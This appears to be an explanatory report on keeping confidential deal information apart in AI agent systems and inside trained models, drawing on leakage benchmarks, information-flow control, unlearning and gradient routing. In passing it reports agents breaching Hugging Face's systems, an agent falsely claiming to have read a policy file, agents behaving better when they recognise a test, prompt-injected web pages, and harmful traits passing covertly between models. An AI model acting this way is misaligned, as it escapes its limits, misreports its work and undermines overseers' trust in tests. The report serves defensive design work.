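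DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least of the models tested, but it passed on only 53 per cent of what the recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93 per cent and disclosed something forbidden in 28 per cent of tasks. When Fu and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, its violation rate fell only to 21 per cent, and the share of needed items it passed on fell to 81 per cent. Ordinary user behaviour also increased violations. The rate nearly doubled when the user pointed the agent to helpful sources without first removing the sensitive ones. The models were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, which is little help to a bank that needs a barrier between colleagues.

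The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave agents explicit rules for handling data and still saw leaks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports 660 runs. Each institute ran 11 tasks, such as processing a refund or enrolling a new employee, ten times on each of three unnamed models. The best model met every safety condition in 57 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35 per cent of Korea's. The weakest did so in 14 and 3 per cent. The institutes used the same models and attribute the gap between their results to differences in the tools and software around them, so a bank could not use either figure as an estimate of its own leak rate. In one run, an agent failed to open the file containing the data-sharing policy, said it had read the file, and then followed a policy it had made up.

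The tests probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. When people checked a sample of the Singapore runs, they disagreed with the AI judge on 18 per cent of its safety verdicts. The judge often mistook an agent's reading of sensitive data for a leak, even if the agent didn't pass the data on. A run also failed if it missed a single condition, and the best model met 84 per cent of the individual conditions in Singapore. A bank could discount these results heavily and still conclude that instructions are too unreliable to separate merger advisers from traders, so Waites is right to prefer removing access.

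### What an access limit leaves open

An agent that can't open a document may still receive its contents through another agent. In Waites's own system, the Critic can't list the source documents but can list feedback reports. Some of these come from the Corroborator, which reads the sources and specifies which claims lack support. Nobody has measured whether this affected the Critic's verdicts. Another agent, the Concierge, handles user requests and can open every document. It sits above the wall, and any message it sends could include something it has read.

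El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much information passes between agents in ordinary work. They used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. In each, a coordinating agent hands work to another agent. The scenario includes a file of sensitive facts, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. They ran the scenarios on five models and compared the pair of agents with a single agent doing the whole job.

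| Where an unneeded sensitive fact appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43% of runs | 27% |
| Messages between the agents | – | 69% |
| Shared memory | – | 47% |

In 42 per cent of the two-agent runs, the agents leaked information in their messages to each other but not in the final answer. A compliance officer who reviewed only the answers would have missed all of these leaks. Deliberate attacks made little difference, since messages leaked information in 69 per cent of runs without an attack and 66 per cent of runs with a strong one. The leaks apparently happened because the coordinator passed on more than the other agent needed.

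El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unneeded fact passed between agents as a leak, even if both agents work for the same people. A bank would object if the receiving agent served the trading desk, but not if both agents served one deal team. The models tested date from 2024, and the share of runs with leaky messages ranged from 28 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96 per cent for Mistral Large.

Memory creates a similar route even when there is only one agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a personal assistant program in which one agent serves several people through different messaging channels. If its owner mentions a health matter in a private chat, the agent can reveal it when the owner's manager asks about scheduling. The remedy was to split the assistant into four agents, one for each kind of relationship, with separate memory files, transcripts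 and search indexes. The agents communicate through a single tool, and software checks every use of it against fixed rules. The software uses a language model to check conditions that depend on the meaning of a reply, such as not revealing why someone is unavailable.

Separate search indexes matter to a bank that gives its staff an AI assistant for finding documents. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes agents that retrieve information and then act on it "under borrowed authority", meaning with somebody else's permissions. Suppose a merger adviser asks such an assistant for everything the bank has on food companies. It can properly return Halden's plan. If she then asks it to draft a note on the sector for the public side, it will be working from material that includes the plan, and the CI-Work results suggest that the plan would sometimes end up in the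 note. An executive above the wall could accidentally leak secrets from every deal in the same way.

A search assistant also makes careless permissions more dangerous, because it can find any file its user can open, including files the user didn't know existed. With Virtu's shared login, a trader still needed some idea of where to look.

*If Agents Were Angels* proposes putting the check between the agent and the data, outside the model. Whoever is responsible for the data decides the most that any agent may receive, and an agent's developer can narrow that permission but can't widen it. At a bank, the merger department would set the limit for its own files, so a developer on the trading floor could not accidentally give the trading desk's AI assistant access to them. The check also covers what the agent sends back, because an agent that is allowed to open a file isn't necessarily allowed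 to share its contents.

All of this assumes that the software works as intended. Waites writes that an agent can't reach a hidden document by any means "short of system modification", but agents have occasionally done something similar. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident that year in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A software barrier still depends on the people who write and configure it, and on agents being unable or unwilling to break it.

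### When the barrier hides the rule too

An agent can also reveal a secret because the barrier has kept it from learning that the information is secret. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a research department with a confidential project called Titan. The department's agent records in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. The marketing department's agent, which has instructions to keep customers informed, reads the log and emails customers about the Titan fix. It has no information that the name is confidential, because that rule exists only in the research department.

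Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, tested eight models on 200 workflows that crossed departments. In 160 of them, completing the task carelessly would break a rule. Each agent's instructions described only the data rules that someone in its department would realistically know. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate, breaking a rule in 14 per cent of the risky cases, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 98 per cent. Several of these models are newer than the ones in CI-Work, so the problem remained in early 2026. The wide range suggests that a cautious model can avoid many violations without knowing the rule, perhaps by declining to send unfamiliar material outside, but such a model would also hold back harmless material.

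Banks handle the same problem through the control room, and Wu and Gong propose something similar for agents. Each message carries a signed tag that identifies where its information came from. Before an agent emails a customer, software on its side checks with the source department's software whether that information may go to outsiders. On Wu and Gong's own benchmark, this caught 96 per cent of the violations. A language model that judged each action separately caught 74 per cent and missed every case where someone could infer the secret from indirect signs.

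But the agent can also learn from a "no". If the trading desk's agent gets a "no" for Orrin and a "yes" for every other food company, it has learned that Orrin is on the watch list, which is meant to be secret. Wu and Gong count this as a leak of at most one bit per question, but one bit is all a trader needs. A bank could instead let the agent trade and have the control room review the trades, as it does with people.

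### Information-flow control with two deal teams

Information-flow control means labelling each piece of data and having software block any action that would send it where its label forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with access control, which only decides whether an agent may use a resource. Information-flow control also tracks the information after the agent has it.

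Suppose one deal team advises Halden and another advises Brask, an invented supermarket chain that wants to sell its factories. Each team has an AI agent. A third agent, the coordinator, books analysts' time for both.

1. The software labels every file from the first deal "Halden" and every file from the second "Brask". Public documents have no label.
2. The Halden agent opens the bid file. The software now attaches the "Halden" label to everything the agent produces, because nobody can reliably tell which later sentence draws on which document.
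3. The agent emails its own team. Everyone on the team has clearance for "Halden", so the software lets the email through. It would block a message to the Brask agent, even if somebody had tricked the Halden agent into writing one.
4. The Halden agent asks the coordinator for an analyst on Thursday. The coordinator has clearance for both deals, so the request goes through, and the coordinator acquires the "Halden" label.
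5. The Brask agent also asks for an analyst, and the coordinator acquires the "Brask" label too.
6. The coordinator tries to tell the Brask agent that an analyst is free on Friday. This message carries both labels, and the Brask agent has clearance for only one. The software blocks it, although it contains no secret.

*SPA* (2026) describes an existing system, FIDES, that works much like this. FIDES combines the labels of everything the planning agent has read and checks each tool call against the combined label. It also keeps a second label for trustworthiness, so that text from an unreliable source, such as a web page with hidden instructions, can't trigger a sensitive action.

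The blocked message in step 6 is an example of label creep, in which labels spread until they obstruct harmless work. The bank could reduce it by labelling parts of an agent's working material separately. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model processes its material as one stream of text that may mix several sources, so it's difficult to establish which sources influenced a sentence it writes.

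The usual solution is a release step, which removes the label from a particular message after a check. The bank could let the coordinator reply only through a form with a name and a day on it. This is simple and would stop almost all leaks, but even a day can reveal something, as a trading limit can. If the bank's specialist in food takeovers has no free day until the 14th, the Brask agent has some evidence that a food takeover is coming.

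Another option is to have a language model read the message first. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and approves the message only if it is unrelated to every record. This checker has to see the protected records, so it also sits above the wall. It is safer there than a senior executive because it only returns a verdict. But it can make mistakes, and it may block a message about analysts because a deal record lists them.

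### What the labels cost

Gregory and colleagues measured how fast labels spread in a simulation without any language models. Agents carried out random tasks of 20 tool calls each. Some calls brought in sensitive data, and every agent that handled the data afterwards took on its label. The researchers measured lost usefulness as the share of calls made under a sensitive label, since a strict system might block those calls.

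With five working agents and four sensitive steps, routing messages through a coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with letting the agents talk directly. Layouts with more direct links had less spreading, with a correlation of −0.96 across only nine layouts. Adding agents also helped, because each one's separate memory confines some of the labels. But the bank would have to monitor every link, and five fully connected agents have 10 links while 20 have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents, which is roughly what a bank does when it creates a private side, reduced the loss in every layout. Every layout still needed a release step.

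*APPA* (2026) tested information-flow control on agents that ran on real language models. When its software blocks an action, it suggests another way to finish the task. Across three models, the agents completed 64 to 77 per cent of their tasks, and none of the attacks on them succeeded. Comparable agents without the enforcement completed 90 to 92.5 per cent, but 30 to 39.5 per cent of the attacks worked. Enforcement thus lowered task completion by between 13 and 28 percentage points. Blocking without suggestions lowered it much more, to 35 per cent on a second set of tasks. The 720 runs without a successful attack repeat the same 24 tasks, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

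A lighter measure can reduce performance less. El Yagoubi and colleagues filtered messages and shared memory to mask any sensitive fact the receiving agent didn't need. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent of runs, and the share of tasks completed fell by about 5 percentage points. However, they had listed in advance which facts were sensitive and which ones each task needed. For a bank, making those lists for every task would be most of the problem.

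In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues varied what each agent could see. The agents had to summarise a meeting for someone who had missed the discussion of a secret about them. One agent sorted the contents into private and public, and a second wrote the summary. In the strictest version, the writer received only the public items. With Llama 3.1 70B, this almost eliminated leaks, but the summaries left out public information in 47 per cent of cases, twice as often as when a single agent did the whole task. When the writer could also see the transcript, leaks rose to 6 per cent and omissions fell to 20 per cent, both lower than for the single agent.

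| Measure | Leaks or successful attacks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to withhold (Fu and colleagues) | 28% to 21% | Needed items conveyed: 93% to 81% |
| Filter on internal messages (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 31.5% to 2.4% | Tasks completed: 79% to 74% |
| Strict withholding, Llama model (Li and colleagues) | 29.5% to 0.5% | Summaries omitting public information: 23.5% to 47% |
| Information-flow control (*APPA*) | 30–39.5% to 0% | Tasks completed: 90–92.5% to 64–77% |

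The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each method still has a drawback, just as tightening an information barrier does for a bank.

With GPT-4o, however, Li and colleagues found that the strict version leaked in 12 per cent of cases, about as often as when the writer could see the transcript. The writer received only what the first agent had labelled public, so the first agent had presumably mislabelled the secrets that leaked. Banks have the same weakness, because their barriers depend on merger advisers recognising that a client's first phone call contains a secret.

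### Secrets pieced together from harmless answers

Labels and filters work on secrets that are stored as data, but a questioner can also infer a secret by combining answers. Suppose the trading desk's agent asks the research department's agent when the next report on Orrin is due, and learns that it is on hold. The travel agent reports that two merger advisers are spending the week in Halden's home city. The staffing agent replies that the specialists in share sales are busy until the 14th. None of these answers is confidential, but together they suggest that Halden is about to buy Orrin and needs to raise money. Human traders can do this too, though colleagues would notice if one of them asked several hundred such questions in an afternoon.

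Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios of this kind. Each agent held a harmless table, for example one that matched customer numbers to names, or customer numbers to purchases. A questioner who combined the answers could work out something private, such as a named person's health worries. Patil and colleagues compared three ways of defending the secret:

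- When the agents simply reasoned about each question before answering, two of the models blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of the sensitive ones.
- When the agents also considered what the questioner might be trying to find out, they blocked 89 to 97 per cent. But the success rate for harmless requests fell to between 53 and 62 per cent, from 65 to 76 per cent with lighter defences.
- When the agents voted, and a single objection was enough to refuse, they blocked 86 to 90 per cent. Harmless requests succeeded 66 to 70 per cent of the time.

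Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for extracting the secret, so a real questioner would probably do worse. Even so, the weak first result is a serious problem for access limits, because every agent stayed within its permissions and none had the secret to begin with.

Checking messages individually doesn't help much either. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) criticises such checks for ignoring what the recipient already knows or could infer. The voting defence does better because the agents pool their records of who has asked what. Like a control room, that pool brings together information from every side of the barrier, so a bank that used it would need to keep the trading desk's agent from reading it.

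### A test that banks cannot run

Most of the tests above give an agent secrets and ask a judge, usually another language model, whether the agent revealed them. This method is bad at detecting leaks that change what an agent does without appearing in anything it writes. The trading studies measured behaviour, but they could only compare traders who differed in many other ways. With AI agents, an investigator can measure behaviour and also control which agents have the secret.

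The method is to plant a fact on one side of the barrier in a random half of the runs and compare what happens on the other side. In the Halden case, an investigator could set up a private-side agent that prepares deal documents, a public-side agent that manages a portfolio of food companies, and whatever coordinator, memory and search tools the bank intends to use. The private side's folder would contain Halden's plan to buy Orrin at $27 in half of the runs, and an equally long plan to refinance a warehouse in the other half. Everything else would be identical. The investigator would decide in advance what to measure, such as whether the public-side agent buys any Orrin shares before the end of the day.

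A bank can't do this with its staff. It can't give its merger advisers fake takeovers to work on for half the year, or make a trader forget a day and repeat it.

Suppose the public-side agent buys Orrin in 34 of the 200 runs with the planted bid (17 per cent) and in 20 of the 200 without it (10 per cent). The gap is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6.7 points by the same calculation as for the hypothetical bank with 300 takeovers, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly 14 points. If the barrier were perfect, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 25 tries, or about once in 17 by an exact calculation, which suits small counts better. This suggests that the barrier leaks, but the investigator should do more runs.

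The hypothetical bank's gap was also 7 points, but there a researcher had to rule out skill, rumours and shared subscriptions as explanations. Here the investigator assigned the secret at random, so these affect both halves equally. Chance is the only innocent explanation left, and more runs would reduce its effect. The test would detect a true gap of 7 points only about half the time with 200 runs in each half, but four times in five with 375. Waites's system cost an average of 29 cents per completed project. At that price, 750 runs would cost about $220, although realistic deal work would probably take longer.

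By planting a fact, an investigator can also find the route it took, which trading records can't show. If the gap persists, the investigator can repeat the test with the shared memory switched off, then with the memory restored and the coordinator removed. If the gap closes when the memory is off, the memory probably carried the secret. The investigator can also read the agents' messages in the 34 runs with purchases. About 20 of those purchases would probably have happened anyway, but a message that mentions a bid would stand out.

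Comparing behaviour matters because agents seldom copy a secret word for word. The investigator could set the planted price at $27.13 and search every message for that number. But El Yagoubi and colleagues found planted markers in only 8 per cent of the leaks they detected. In 82 per cent, the agent had put the secret in other words. A purchase of Orrin shares would count as evidence of a leak however the information reached the public-side agent, including through a changed booking or a refusal that the agent had interpreted correctly.

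An agent that receives the secret but has no reason to use it will behave normally, so the test can miss the leak unless the task makes the secret valuable. An agent may also recognise the test and behave unusually well. The Singapore AI Safety Institute noticed that agents tended to assume they were in an artificial scenario when the data included obviously fake phone numbers and email addresses. Four hundred runs of one scenario are also weak evidence about other scenarios, so the investigator should vary the companies, the deals and the kind of secret.

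Even if the agent bought Orrin in 20 of 200 runs in each half, the true gap could be as large as 6 points. With 2,000 runs in each half and the same 10 per cent rate, the limit would be about 2 points. The planted secret must also be newly invented. If the developers trained the model behind both agents on the bank's old deal files, its weights may already contain real secrets from both sides, and comparing the two halves of the test would not reveal this.

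## Barriers inside a single AI model

Suppose the bank trains the model behind its AI agents on its deal files, including Halden's plan to buy Orrin. The bank can give each agent separate folders, tools and memory, but all the agents run on the same model. The trading desk's agent therefore benefits from whatever the model learned from the merger department's files.

### Why a trained model has no private side

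A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of each word with the actual text, and works out how a small change to each weight would improve the predictions. It applies these changes, together called the gradient, and moves on to the next passage. Training on Halden's plan therefore slightly adjusts a huge number of weights, which also hold grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model has learned.

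A single AI model uses the same weights to answer a trader as it does to answer a merger adviser. The bank can lock a folder and log who opens it, but it can't do either with a fact in the weights, because nobody can locate the fact.

The bank could train the model to refuse traders' questions about Orrin, but the model would still contain the fact. This resembles telling an agent to be discreet, which is unreliable. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler version, which uses the user's permissions to shift the model's internal calculations towards or away from answering. The method leaves the weights unchanged because, the paper argues, separating privileged knowledge from general ability is "nearly impossible" without degrading the model. Several groups have tried to separate them anyway, and their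 results suggest that this view is too pessimistic.

### Leaving material out of training

The simplest way to keep information out of a model is never to train on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge of biology that might help make a weapon. Their software removed every training document that contained two or more words from a blocklist, about 8.4 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

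O'Brien and colleagues found that the standard test was a poor measure of what a model doesn't know. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models scored about the same as an unfiltered model. Filtering could be undone, but it withstood deliberate attempts more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

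The filtered models could still use hazardous facts given in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Keeping Halden's plan out of the training data would therefore achieve little if the trading desk's agent could open the file.

This limitation can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. A bank could likewise train its model on no deal files and let each deal team's agent open only its own folder. For a specific secret such as Halden's bid, this looks like the best approach in this section, because the barrier is then a file permission that the bank can check, log and withdraw when the deal ends.

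Filtering confidential material out of training works less well for abilities that come from absorbing a lot of it. A model trained on thousands of old deals might give better merger advice than one that looks things up, and a bank that filters out the deals loses that benefit for everybody. To keep both the benefit and the barrier, the bank would need to train two models, one with the deals and one without.

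Filtering also depends on recognising the sensitive material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Setting the classifier to flag fewer documents would spare more harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. Skills are a harder case because they involve facts but don't depend on any particular document.

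### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone could later download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training and published results with and without the cuts. On Moonshot's test of exploiting flaws in real software, a version trained on that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. Its predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

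The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the uncut model's 57-point gain over K3.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed the hacking ability rising as it trained the model further. It traced the rise to two sources, security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. There are several reasons why so much ability could have survived:

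- Attacking software uses many of the same skills as repairing it, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and persisting through failed attempts. Moonshot kept the training that teaches these skills because customers want them.
- Moonshot didn't start from scratch. On the Kimi website, it describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data probably stayed.
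- The filters may have missed some of the material.
- The test supplies the program's source code and a short hint, so a model may not need to recall much. The filtered biology models also did well when the prompt contained the facts.

General skill is probably the biggest reason. Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro scored 48 points more than K3, so the extra ability must have come from the further training, either from the ordinary tasks or from security material that the filters missed. Moonshot could find out which by training a third version with fewer ordinary programming tasks, although that version would presumably be a worse product.

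Filtering reduced the model in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* to guessing but barely slowed Moonshot's. *Deep Ignorance* filtered all the training data from the beginning and tested recall, while Moonshot filtered only the later stages and tested a skill. Either difference could explain the gap.

Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of that model to behind it. The cuts made a difference by Moonshot's standard, but they did not create a barrier between the public and the ability to hack.

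A bank would have a similar problem with a model that is good at guessing takeovers. Even if the bank deleted every document about Halden, the model might still pick out Orrin as a likely target, as a good trader might.

### Confining a topic to some of the weights

Filtering leaves nobody with the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced another approach, which is to train on everything but control where in the model each topic is stored. Before the software changes the weights, it multiplies the changes by a mask, typically of ones and zeros, that depends on the passage. A one lets a change through and a zero blocks it, so a passage about viruses can alter only the weights that the developer has set aside for viruses.

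Shilov and colleagues improved the method and used it to confine biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia:

1. They set aside a small part of each layer of the model for biology. It comprised one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do most of the remaining processing.
2. When an article labelled as biology came up, the model used all its weights to make predictions, but the software changed only the reserved ones.
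3. For a tenth of the other articles, the software switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them.
4. It trained on the remaining articles in the normal way, changing any weight.
5. After training, it set the reserved weights to zero. A copy saved before this step still has the biology.

At any given level of general ability, the model without its reserved weights predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data did. This was true even though the fourth step seems to leave a gap in the barrier, since an article about a medieval plague may contain a good deal of biology. The method reduced general ability about as much as training with 5 per cent less computing power would. Its effect was about seven times as hard to reverse as that of a standard method for removing knowledge, and as hard to reverse as that of strict filtering.

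To measure how much got past the labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabelled. With the reserved weights off, the model's Spanish was as good as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the shared weights. With filtering, all of it would have leaked. The leak rate fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

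Labelling errors do less damage here because the reserved weights soon become the best part of the model for predicting Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes those weights, even without a mask. In a bank, nothing steers a secret back to the private side if an adviser fails to recognise it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea from two versions of a model to several. It adds a small module for each restricted topic to every layer, next to a core that is always on. The provider switches on only the modules each user has permission to use. One model trained this way came close to matching five models that each had different material filtered out. A bank could have a core trained on public documents, a module for Halden's deal and another for the sale of Brask's factories.

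Halden's adviser would then use the core and one module. But the bank would have to set up the modules during the model's main training, which is expensive, and the bank takes on new deals all the time. The method suits a lasting restriction, such as one on hazardous biology, much better than a deal that is secret only until it is announced.

It is also unclear how well the method works in full-size models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied it to unwanted habits that models pick up in reinforcement learning, using models of 8 and 32 billion weights. The largest model it had been used on before that had 5 billion. K3, which Moonshot built on, has 2.8 trillion. The falling leak rate is encouraging, but it was measured in models tens of thousands of times smaller than K3.

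### Add-on weights for each permission level

Adapters suit temporary secrets better. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the original ones. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables of weights to a large one. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter made from a 4,096 by 8 table and an 8 by 4,096 table has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

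Separate adapters are the closest thing inside a model to a bank's private side. The bank could train one adapter on Halden's files and another on Brask's. This training wouldn't change the shared weights, so a trader using the model without adapters could get nothing from either set of files. When a deal ended, the bank could delete that deal's adapter.

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes two systems of this kind. AdapterSwap trains an adapter for each access level and combines the appropriate ones when somebody uses the model. Permissioned LLMs, by Jayaraman and colleagues, uses adapters and similar techniques to separate subject areas. The main drawback is maintaining all the adapters, which would be a noticeable burden for a large bank with hundreds of live deals.

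The software that picks the adapter becomes the barrier. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, a system that requires the user's request to contain a secret key. When the key was wrong or missing, LOCKET greatly reduced the leakage of personal details from models trained on material such as the emails of the failed energy company Enron. With the right key, the models remained about as useful as unprotected ones. But LOCKET controls only which adapter is used, so anyone with the right key can draw on everything that adapter has learned, including from files that the bank trained it on by mistake.

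An executive above the wall would presumably need every adapter switched on, so the adapters would not keep the deals apart in anything the model wrote for that person.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

After training a model on everything, a developer may want to remove some of what it learned. This is called unlearning, and it is difficult because damaging a model's knowledge of one topic tends to damage its knowledge of others. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods with one of their own, REX. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights. An ideal method would lower the first score to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, and leave the second unchanged.

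| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% |
| REX | 32.4% | 77.2% |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the hazardous texts, and it made the model collapse. NPO is a gentler version that avoids the collapse but removes little of the hazardous knowledge. RMU scrambles the model's internal calculations when it processes hazardous text and is meant to leave them intact for everything else.

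REX moves hazardous knowledge into a few parts of a model and then removes those parts. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of each layer into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In Qwen3.5, a component called the router picks eight of 256. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the ones that were used much more for hazardous texts than for ordinary ones. In further training, hazardous passages changed only the new experts and ordinary passages changed only the old ones, while the router learned to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, they removed the new experts and used a light version of RMU on what remained.

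The cleaned model scored 80.8 per cent on hazardous biology with the new experts and 32.4 per cent without them. A provider could therefore give authorised researchers the version with them and the public the version without them. The public version scored about 5 points lower than the original on general knowledge, but more than half of that loss was in biology and health subjects, which make up only 15 per cent of the questions.

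The separation was less complete in another model, Intern-S2. Removing the new experts lowered its biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, so most of the knowledge was still in the rest of the model. The clean-up then lowered the score to 29.6, but it also damaged the private version, which scored 61.9 per cent with the new experts back in place, against 83.4 for the original. Still, the new experts held some specific knowledge, because removing the same number of old experts at random made almost no difference.

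Knowledge removed from a model can often be recovered. Jin and colleagues tested two removal methods, RMU and REX, on Qwen3.5. They found that routine further training brought the model's biology score back up to 78.3 per cent after RMU, but only to 42.8 per cent after REX.

This matters less to a bank that keeps the weights on its own computers than to a company like Moonshot that publishes them. But a bank that updates its model every few months could accidentally restore old secrets, so it would have to repeat the tests after each update.

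### Facts pieced together from what is left

All these methods depend on deciding which passages contain the secret. Training data can reveal a secret without mentioning it, just as a risk manager can by cutting a trading limit. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave a model further training only on distances between known cities and a city labelled with a code number. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it correctly, although no training document had named it. In another experiment, a model trained on individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased.

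This resembles the trading desk's agent working out Halden's plan from harmless answers about travel and staffing. But an agent has to ask questions, which leaves a record, whereas here the model combines the facts during training. Suppose the bank removes every document that mentions the Orrin bid but trains its model on calendars, travel bookings and lists of busy specialists. The model might then link Halden with Orrin, even though a filter that checked each document separately would have passed them all.

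Treutlein, Choi and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts. Their tests used thousands of examples pointing to the same answer, while a single takeover would leave far fewer traces. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in many such results, the extra training mostly pushes the model's calculations in one constant direction, towards a concept it already has, such as Paris. If so, the model is not really reasoning its way to the secret, but that would hardly reassure Halden. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the unreliability may not last.

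A bank could filter more widely and remove the calendars too. Shilov and colleagues tested something similar in their Wikipedia experiment, using a strict filter that removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology. This removed more of the model's biology knowledge but also made it worse at the neighbouring subjects.

### Traits that pass between related models

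Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and a bank might use this as a barrier. Its private-side model, trained on the deal files, could write harmless training material for a public-side model, and a compliance officer could check every page. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such checks can miss what one model passes to another. In one experiment, a model that had been told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. A second model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

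The same thing happened with a model trained into harmful behaviour, even after the researchers deleted numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or nearly the same weights.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose both models start with weights *w*, and training has moved the first to *w* + *d*, where *d* is small and contains whatever that model has learned, including the love of owls. While the second model is still at *w*, their outputs on any input differ by about *g·d*, where *g* is the gradient of the output at *w*. Training the second model to copy the first on that input moves its weights by a small multiple of (*g·d*)*g*. The component of this movement along *d* is proportional to (*g·d*)², which can't be negative. So, to a first approximation, copying the first model on any input, even a list of numbers, either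 moves the second model towards it or leaves the distance unchanged. If the two had started from different weights, *g* and *d* would refer to different models and the argument would fail.

In the experiments, models passed on preferences and general behaviour. The results do not show that a specific fact, such as Halden's price of $27, could travel in a list of numbers, and the algebra doesn't predict how much of any particular fact would get through. But a general tendency could still be useful to a trader. If the private-side model had come to favour food companies because the bank was working on several food mergers, the public-side model might come to favour them too.

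The bank can largely avoid this by building the public-side model from another developer's weights, since the effect did not pass between unrelated models. It would then lose the convenience of adapting a single model for both sides, which is how most firms would start.
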